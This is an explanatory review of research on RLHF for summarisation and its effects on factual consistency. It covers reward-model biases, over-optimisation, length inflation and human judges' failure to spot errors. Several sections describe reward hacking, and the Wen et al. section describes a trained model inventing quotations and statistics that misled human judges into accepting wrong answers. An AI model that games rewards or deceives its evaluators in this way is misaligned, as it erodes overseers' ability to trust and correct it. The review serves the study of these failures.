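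Any unsupported statement, however small, limited a summary's accuracy score to 5, and a substantial one limited it to 4. The overall rating had no such limit. In one post, an 18-year-old was unsure whether the girl he had taken out a few times considered him her boyfriend. In his own summary, he called their feelings "obviously mutual". The summary received 4 for accuracy, presumably because of that claim, but 7 for coverage and 6 overall. The post's title, copied word for word as a summary, received 7 for accuracy, 2 for coverage and 2 overall. Across all the models, coverage was closely correlated with overall quality, so training on overall choices strongly rewarded covering more.

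The models also summarised news articles well, although their feedback training had used only Reddit posts. The larger feedback model averaged 5.25 for overall quality, close to the 5.40 of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries had a little over half as many characters. It also copied less than the supervised Reddit model, sharing fewer word pairs with the source on both Reddit and news. Copying would have been an easy way to stay consistent, and the feedback-trained models in an earlier OpenAI project, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, had mostly copied.

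Errors still appeared in the news summaries. One article was about an airline removing a family from a plane after their 19-month-old daughter would not sit still. In the larger feedback model's summary, the airline called its action justified, and labellers gave the summary a 7 for accuracy. They gave a 4 to the smaller model's summary, which presented the airline's defence as a finding by stating that the incident "was later determined to have been justified".

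The study did not test feedback against an equally expensive set of carefully written summaries, because writing those would have cost too much. Some of the gain over the supervised models may therefore come from the labour that went into the data rather than from the use of people's comparisons of summaries.

### Testing the reward model

A reward model that agrees with people on ordinary pairs may still miss particular kinds of error, so the researchers built pairs in which one summary was better by design. When they swapped the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller model did so 92.9% of the time.

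They also had labellers improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people chose it (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. (A table in the appendix gives these two figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the model scored it higher 89.2% of the time, and people chose it 88.6% of the time.

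This length bias matters for factual consistency because the simplest way to correct an unsupported claim is to delete it, which shortens the summary. The reward model was weakest on the kind of edit that removes invented claims. The swapped roles, by contrast, are obvious intrinsic errors. None of the published tests inserts a plausible extra detail, like the election year in the Goldsmith summary.

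The test closest to a check of factual consistency used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries, attributing to each writer a question that the post had not asked. The smaller reward model usually preferred the altered summary, scoring the original higher only 34.3% of the time, while the larger model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, and the smaller model had apparently learned that a good summary ends with a request for it. The larger model did worse on another test, which compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

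### Over-optimisation

PPO pushes a policy towards whatever raises the reward, including flaws such as these. To see how far training could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, using weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the references. Light training improved the summaries. As training went further, the reward model predicted more gains but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

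At a KL divergence of about 250, the model's summaries had become strange and ungrammatical. In one post, an athletic 28-year-old man in San Jose wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered if he was too old. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended by asking for help to change a policy that the post never mentioned.

Such summaries still convey the rough gist, as the researchers remark, but they also repeat the same invented story. Posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a colleague who watched Netflix at work all became tales of a stubborn person and a reasonable compromise someone had offered, followed by a plea for help. Over-optimisation produced unsupported claims on a large scale because the model put a formula that scored well into every summary, whatever the post said.

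It would take a great many human judgements to chart this effect precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

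gold score = d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. If a is three times b, for example, the score peaks at a d of about 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55, and the gain is gone by a divergence of about 400. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the score peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same divergence.

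The KL penalty made no difference to the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only kept the policy closer to that model, which a team could also do by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. A gold model also scores consistently, which a group of 80 labellers does not.

Over-optimisation can also occur with a penalty of ordinary strength. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model ended with divergences of about 50 and 85, although β was 0.05 as in the original study. Both earned a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the penalty was subtracted, so choosing runs by reward alone would have favoured them. But their summaries contained whole sentences run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them to the references less than 20% of the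 time. The 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way, won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

The project required a lot of computing and labour for its time. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for a day. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling and a good deal of the researchers' time.

### What later practice kept and replaced

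The basic sequence is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the standard process and adds that companies usually run it more than once. The prompts in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still define the rating scales for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in almost the same words as the 2020 instructions.

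Preference training is now a smaller part of training language models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model in eight stages, with RLHF last. The early stages reward things that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The team left human-style preferences until the end because that reward is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the model less time to exploit it. They collected no new human labels. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for models that mainly reason or carry out tasks with checkable results. Summaries have no single correct answer, so summarising is among the open-ended tasks for which developers still use preferences.

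Language models are increasingly replacing human labellers as judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took 30,823 prompts from two well-known collections of human preferences, but ignored the preferences and used a language model to score new answers against written criteria. Other teams have switched to DPO, which does not remove the danger of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve of Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods.

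Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular successor to PPO that needs no value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the average is 0.5, training makes an answer with a reward of 0.8 more likely and one with a reward of 0.3 less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. PPO is still used, including in the experiments in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025).

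Opinions on the KL penalty differ. Lambert treats it as the one lasting safeguard against over-optimisation, while others tend to disappear from one generation of models to the next. But two studies of training with an AI judge, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), describe runs with the penalty switched off. The second study penalised length directly instead. Answers lost reward once they passed 4,096 tokens, up to half a point at 8,192.

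Length bias has been hard to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it from the 2020 study to today's reward models, and notes that judges with written criteria have a similar problem. About 90% of the weight in one set of criteria went to things an answer should include, and longer answers include more. The best correction tested in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models* still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, where 0 means no relation.

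Training can turn such a bias into a large change in behaviour. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO on a preference reward doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward took length into account, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That test measures overall preference, so the higher score does not show whether the answers contained fewer unsupported claims.

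## What overall preferences do to factual consistency

People like summaries better after a model has trained on their overall preferences. It is less clear whether the summaries are also more factually consistent, because few researchers have counted unsupported claims in the same model's output before and after the training. The existing counts mostly show fewer unsupported claims than in a purely pretrained model's output. Comparisons with good supervised models are mixed, and in one prominent case preference training led to more unsupported claims.

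### Accuracy by copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries of each text, and the researchers used 60,000 labels for each kind of text. The researchers trained one version on these preferences straight after pretraining, and another after supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries. They then read 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each version and counted those in which the source supported every statement.

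| Training after pretraining | Reddit summaries fully supported | News summaries fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The version trained only on preferences did so well because it copied whole sentences from the source, and copied sentences usually stay true. It did this 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The copying was selective. About 78% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:".

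Ziegler and colleagues instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied from the source, which produced accurate summaries, and training reinforced the copying. The researchers doubted that this was the whole explanation, because labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They suspected that some labellers did little more than check whether sentences appeared in the source, which is quick to do. If so, the model learned to copy because labellers rewarded copying, and the accuracy was a by-product.

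The version with supervised fine-tuning copied far less, 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It reworded the source, often badly, swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. After preference training, the number of supported summaries rose from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, but differences that small could easily be chance. The KL penalty may also have kept the model rewording as it did before preference training.

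Labellers preferred the copying model to the rewording one 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, so they favoured the more consistent summaries. But a user could get similar consistency by reading the article's first few sentences, which labellers liked slightly better than the copying model's summaries. Most summarisers now reword their source, and for them the relevant result is the gain of four supported summaries in 60.

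### Invented content in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI next applied the method to general instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example outputs for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3, then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to produce the final models, called InstructGPT.

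Some of the test prompts asked for a summary of a supplied text or an answer based on it. Labellers checked the outputs for information that was not in the text and found some in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

This comparison covers two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a blog post about the same project, separates them, giving rates of invented content of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the invented content, and preference training brought some of it back. The post's 17.2% differs from the paper's 21%, perhaps because the researchers trained two variants of InstructGPT, but both figures are more than twice the supervised rate.

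The same preference training reduced factual consistency on another test but improved factual accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come with no source text. On TruthfulQA, the supervised models scored 0.206 and InstructGPT scored 0.413.

The instructions may explain part of this. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking outputs for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The mix of prompts may matter too. Summarisation, questions about a supplied text and extraction made up under 9% of the prompts used to train the reward model. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where making things up is the task, and a reward model trained mostly on such prompts may give too little reward for staying within a source. The researchers tested neither explanation.

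The supervised models were also unusually hard to beat, because they had learned from outputs that contractors wrote on request, not from flawed reference summaries like XSum's. The rates combine models of three sizes, and the post gives no margins of error. Still, this is one of the best before-and-after comparisons available, because the project, labellers and starting models were the same.

### Two later comparisons

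Automatic checkers have since scored the output of several models trained on human preferences about overall quality. Ye and colleagues used three of these models, all of which summarised Reddit posts, as a baseline for their own method of training on checkers' scores.

| Model | Training | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Supervised | 84.9 | 43.2 |
| BART | Overall preferences | 73.1 | 41.5 |
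| GPT-J | Supervised | 89.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-J | Overall preferences | 81.5 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | As released | 91.4 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Overall preferences | 90.2 | 64.1 |

AlignScore fell for every model. FactCC fell for two models but rose for GPT-J, so we can't tell from these scores whether GPT-J became more or less consistent. Both scores fell for LLaMA, but one fell by 1.2 points and the other by 9.6.

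The rows are not equally good evidence. Ye and colleagues used a publicly available GPT-J model already trained on preferences, and its earlier training may have differed from that of their supervised version. LLaMA had already been through RLHF before its release, so its two rows show the effect of a further round. BART comes closest to a clean test, but two measures of general quality also fell, including ROUGE, from 25.8 to 22.6, so a poor training run could have damaged the whole model. BART is also small, with 406 million parameters.

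Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare these models' summaries with those from their own method, considering informativeness, coherence, readability and factual consistency. Their method's summaries had AlignScores of about 94 but won only 39% to 43% of the comparisons with the preference-trained models. When they asked for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail, which the researchers considered excessive.

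In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model to assess whether summaries followed from their sources. They scored summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published from their larger model trained on human feedback. For comparison, Roit and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on the Reddit reference summaries.

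| Source texts | Model | Summaries entailed | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Supervised | 94.1% | 27.7 |
| Reddit | Human feedback | 94.6% | 37.1 |
| News | Supervised | 92.5% | 30.1 |
| News | Human feedback | 91.5% | 32.7 |

The consistency rates are almost equal, but on Reddit the feedback model's summaries were a third longer, so they had more chances to include an unsupported claim. If every word carried the same risk of an unsupported claim, lengthening the supervised summaries by a third would lower their rate from 94.1% to about 92.2%, and the feedback model scored higher than that. On news, where the lengths were closer, the same calculation gives 91.9%, and the feedback model scored 91.5%.

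None of this shows what the feedback did, because the feedback model did not start from the supervised model it was compared with. For the supervised model, Roit and colleagues used T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI's feedback model started from an OpenAI model with 6.7 billion. The two differ in size, pretraining data and the way they generate text. Roit and colleagues' figures are compatible with the entailment model passing 90% of the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's supervised model, which would mean that feedback improved consistency, or 97%, which would mean that feedback reduced it.

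The entailment model also missed many errors, so it could easily miss a difference between two models. On XSum, it classified 64% of a supervised model's summaries as supported, while human raters accepted only 27% of a sample of 100.

### Detail against error in one score

A labeller who picks the better summary gives one answer to several questions at once. Suppose two summaries of the article about the Lucca earthquake differ as follows:

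- The short one reads "A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck north of Lucca."
- The long one reads "A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck north of Lucca and was felt in Milan and Florence, where people ran into the streets."

The article supports the detail about Milan and Florence but contains nothing about anyone running into the streets. If a reward model added 0.8 for the supported detail and subtracted 0.5 for the invented one, the long summary would score 0.3 more than the short one, and the model would predict that 57% of labellers would prefer the long summary. The 0.8 and 0.5 are made up, and a real reward model does not add up parts so neatly.

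| Change to the short summary | Change in score | Preferred to the short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the invented detail only | −0.5 | 38% |
| Adds both details | +0.3 | 57% |
| Adds the supported detail only | +0.8 | 69% |

In this example, labellers notice the error and penalise it. A summary with only the supported detail would score highest, and a model that can reliably write one will learn to do so. But a model that cannot add detail without also adding errors gets more reward for adding both than for leaving both out, unless the penalty for the invented claim exceeds 0.8.

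A narrow preference can have a large effect on what the model writes. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that would earn the highest possible reward after the KL penalty:

best policy's probability of a summary ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. A gap of 0.3 means that only 57% of labellers prefer the long summary, but with the 2020 study's β of 0.05, it multiplies the odds of the long summary by e^6, or about 400. If the starting model wrote the short summary 100 times as often as the long one, the best policy would write the long one about four times as often as the short one.

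Real training does not go that far. In a simpler task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward, their policies were still well short of it after two million samples. A stronger penalty also weakens the effect. With a β of 0.1, which they used for news, the multiplier is about 20 rather than 400. But a stronger penalty reduces the influence of every score difference, including those that favour supported claims.

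This trade-off would explain why GPT-4o-mini preferred the more detailed but less consistent summaries in Ye and colleagues' test. It also fits the 2020 study, in which coverage improved more than any other quality. Neither study measured how much the reward models added for detail or deducted for errors, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Why the 2020 accuracy ratings rose

In the 2020 study, labellers rated the feedback models as more accurate than the supervised models used as their starting point. That seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where invented content became more common. The two projects used similar methods but started from different models and measured errors differently.

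OpenAI's 2020 supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users hastily wrote for their own posts, so feedback could improve on them fairly easily. The supervised versions of GPT-3 learned from contractors' careful work and invented content in only 7.8% of outputs, so feedback had little room to lower that rate and more room to raise it.

The measures also differ in whether they account for the severity of an error. In 2020, labellers could give a summary with an unsupported claim up to 5 out of 7 for accuracy, while the InstructGPT labellers answered only yes or no to whether an output contained one. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 summaries contain a serious error and get a 2, while the rest get a 7. The average is 6.5. After training, 20 summaries contain a small error and get a 5, while the rest get a 7. The average rises to 6.6, although twice as many summaries contain an unsupported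 claim. Preference training could plausibly have this effect, because labellers are likely to reject a summary that gets the story wrong and accept one that adds a small unsupported detail.

Both projects used their own labellers for the training data and the evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", since a model may learn to exploit quirks in how a particular group judges. Errors that the labellers tend to overlook can therefore be missed in both training and evaluation. AlignScore and the entailment models have weaknesses too, but not necessarily the same ones, so their scores can fall even when labellers see an improvement.

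Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. BART had the largest drop in AlignScore, and it is less than a third as large as the smaller of the 2020 models. Small models may be more likely to make errors when they add detail. No study has varied size, starting data and measure separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Training on overall preferences may help most when the starting model makes frequent, obvious errors, and may do harm when the starting model rarely makes any. The results fit this pattern but do not prove it. A team that starts with a carefully trained supervised model should therefore count unsupported claims before and after preference training, using the same texts, length limit and checkers, rather than rely on win rate alone.

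### Overstatement and misreporting in newer models

Some unsupported claims add no new names or numbers but make a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. It counted three kinds of broadening: dropping the limits on who or what a result applied to, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

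One study found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease. Milder changes also counted as broadening. For example, ChatGPT changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a finding about coffee and heartbeats, which many readers would accept.

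Peters and Chin-Yee found that 20 of 100 medical abstracts already stated a conclusion in broad terms. In summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the number rose by between 26 and 73, depending on the model and the prompt. They also compared summaries of medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

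Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that feedback training may be partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to cautious ones. Their experiment could not test this, because it compared finished products that differ in size, data and every stage of training, and included no versions from before the feedback stage. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Anthropic also trains Claude on preferences. Sampling plays a part as well as training. Summaries generated at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most probable words, had 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion than those generated at 0.7.

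A better test is to compare versions of one model saved at each stage of training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, two families of open models. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which in one document agreed with what models generally learn in training and in the other contradicted it. Another language model judged whether each model's summaries reported the claim as written. A summary could add a separate disclaimer and still pass.

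The researchers measured how much less often a model reported the contradicting claims than the agreeing ones. A gap of zero would mean the model reported both equally often.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

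DPO started from the supervised version of each model, so these comparisons show the same model before and after DPO. The change was greatest for documents that made false or prejudiced claims about subjects such as health, science and social groups. The larger Tulu model reported 90.9% of those claims correctly after supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% after DPO. Its summaries stated the opposite of the source, without indicating the change, in 6.2% of cases before DPO and 46.9% after.

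Zahraei and colleagues think the preference pairs caused this by marking faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse choice. But safety examples do not seem to be the only cause. In a separate training run without safety data, supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 8.7 points, and DPO added another 11.5.

The experiment concerns preference training in general and does not isolate the effect of human labels, since AI judges can also supply preference pairs. Its documents were also chosen to conflict with what a model has learned, which most articles people want summarised do not. But the errors are intrinsic, meaning that they contradict the source, and a team that looked only for invented additions would miss them.

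## How well people spot factual errors, and what helps them

Preference training can discourage an unsupported claim only if the judges notice it, and often they don't. In one comparison, crowdworkers flagged about a third as many inconsistent responses as more careful readers did, and an even smaller share when the wording sounded confident. AI assistance can help, but judges who had it still missed more than half of the flaws planted in one experiment.

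### What goes into an overall rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked two groups of crowdworkers to judge the same 900 responses. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The other group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors: whether the response was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant, badly formatted, self-contradictory, factually wrong or inconsistent with the prompt, and whether it refused a reasonable request or offered things a chatbot can't do.

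The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, or how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were human-written texts from the datasets. A response was "inconsistent" if it misrepresented or changed information in the prompt, which in a summary is roughly an intrinsic error. It was "factually wrong" if it said something false about the world, whatever the prompt said.

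The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall scores from the ten error marks. Each weight is an estimate of how far the score drops when that error is present. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and by much more than factual errors or inconsistency did. Four kinds of error had no weight, probably because each appeared in fewer than 1% of responses.

A low weight could mean that people don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them. The regression can't separate the two, because the people who gave the scores were not the people who marked the errors.

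The error marks had problems too, because a poor overall impression of a response seems to have influenced how annotators answered specific questions about it. As an attention check, the researchers included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these lower than the real responses over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither quality depends on the prompt.

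Marking errors first also apparently made annotators count them more heavily in their overall scores. These annotators' scores followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did.

### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain answers and another for authoritative, persuasive ones. Two more varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses as before. The researchers also checked 300 responses carefully themselves, to estimate the true error rates. These are the results without the responses that refused to answer:

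| Tone requested | Inconsistent, by crowdworkers | Inconsistent, by researchers | Factually wrong, by crowdworkers | Factually wrong, by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowdworkers flagged inconsistencies at a third of the researchers' rate in ordinary responses and at about an eighth of it in assertive ones.

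The researchers' figures are rough because the 300 responses were divided among five conditions, leaving about 60 for each rate. The difference between 15.2% and 19.3% is therefore about two responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures use the most common answer for each response, so an error that only one of four people noticed would not count.

The crowdworkers also worked fast. They were asked to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for each pair of responses and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

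A rough calculation shows how such misses could weaken a reward model's penalty for factual errors. Suppose two summaries are equally good except that one misstates the source, and a labeller who overlooks the error chooses at random. If labellers notice a third of such errors, they choose the consistent summary about 67% of the time, and the reward model learns to deduct about 0.7 points for the error. If confident wording reduces the share they notice to 13%, they choose the consistent summary about 57% of the time, and the deduction falls to about 0.3. A language model could then recover more than half of the lost reward by using more confident wording, without correcting the error.

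Raters may also reward confidence directly. In the second experiment, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The direction of cause is unclear, since a good answer may come across as more assertive. But the result fits Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that raters prefer confident statements.

The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is much weaker. It comes from comparing finished models, mainly Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Command 52B, from the company Cohere. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. However, the two models differ in size, data and developer, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so this is not a comparison of training with and without human preferences. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere. Hosking and colleagues call the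 evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the test with equivalent base models. (In one of their examples, Llama 2 had no instruction about tone and would not explain how to make sloe gin, warning that it might be illegal in some places. Few readers would call that assertive.)

### Three minutes with a long passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training makes a model's errors harder to catch. It used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. Judges saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. To read the whole passage in that time, they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute.

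The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO in two runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's assessments of arguments about the same kind of question. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Judges then assessed the answers Llama 2 7B gave to 250 questions before and after training.

| | Task-specific reward | General reward |
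|---|---|---|
| Answers that judges approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

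Carelessness doesn't explain well why the judges made more mistakes after the model was trained. The researchers hired 45 people, gave each ten practice cases, and kept the 35 who did not simply agree with the model or make too many mistakes. They paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The judges used the full three minutes on answers from both the original and the trained model, and about three quarters of them made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

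The judges' comments suggest that the trained model kept to one side and invented better evidence. The original model's invented evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with long invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage out of context. A judge who looks up such a quotation will find it in the passage and may take that as proof.

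### Did the model see the passage?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how much of this resulted from ordinary RLHF. They found that the experiment's code cut the passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the model in training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not distinguish a correct argument from a merely plausible one.

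A model in that position can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

The researchers then corrected the set-up for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage and required the policy to give its reasoning before its answer. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

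In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original training. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but some of the original effect must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

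Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design. They argued that real judges with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many developers still cut long texts in training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the omission. A table in its appendix does list what each model received, and the passage is not included, but the paper does not discuss this.

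The re-examination covers one of the two rewards for these questions and does not repeat the human study. Even before RLHF, judges who had the whole passage in front of them accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, and this finding does not depend on the training faults. It is now doubtful that training with a reward model that can see the source would have the same effect.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only for correct answers. Its answers were correct more often, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards.

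A team training a summarisation model can accidentally hide part of the source from the reward model if its software cuts long articles to fit the reward model's input limit. The reward model then cannot check claims about the missing text, and may score a plausible invention as highly as a fact.

### When the judge has not read the source

Some sources are too long for any judge to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels of over 100,000 words on average. Reading a book took a labeller more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. The researchers therefore divided the work into steps:

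1. A program splits the book into sections of about 600 tokens, and the model summarises each section.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
3. The model repeats this with the new summaries until one summary covers the book, usually after four rounds.

Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level. A single task took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. But above the lowest level, they checked a summary only against the text the model had received, which was made up of other summaries it had written. A summary could therefore repeat a false claim from the level below and still count as accurate.

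In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level, who saw only the model's summary, would have had no reason to suspect an error.

Errors of this kind add up. If 97% of claims stay accurate at each level of summarizing, only about 89% will still match the book after four levels, although a labeller checking any single level would find 97% of them supported. Wu and colleagues found that ratings for whole-book summaries were well below the ratings at any single level. Labellers also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which made the training signal noisier at higher levels.

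The researchers tested the final summaries by having two labellers read each of 40 books published in 2020. These readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. They most often reported that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions, an error that a judge who sees only the summaries is unlikely to catch.

The researchers considered letting labellers consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but decided against it because their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens and because it would have made the labellers' task harder. A person can still check an isolated fact by tracing it down through the summaries to the section it came from. Newer models can read far more at once and need fewer intermediate summaries, but a person still needs 12 hours to read the book.

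### What helps judges find errors

The simplest remedy is to ask judges a separate question about consistency, which makes them look for inconsistencies they might otherwise ignore. Hosking and colleagues found that the question also affects the overall scores people give afterwards. But it is not enough, since crowdworkers in their study had separate questions about inconsistency and factual errors and still reported far fewer of them than the researchers did.

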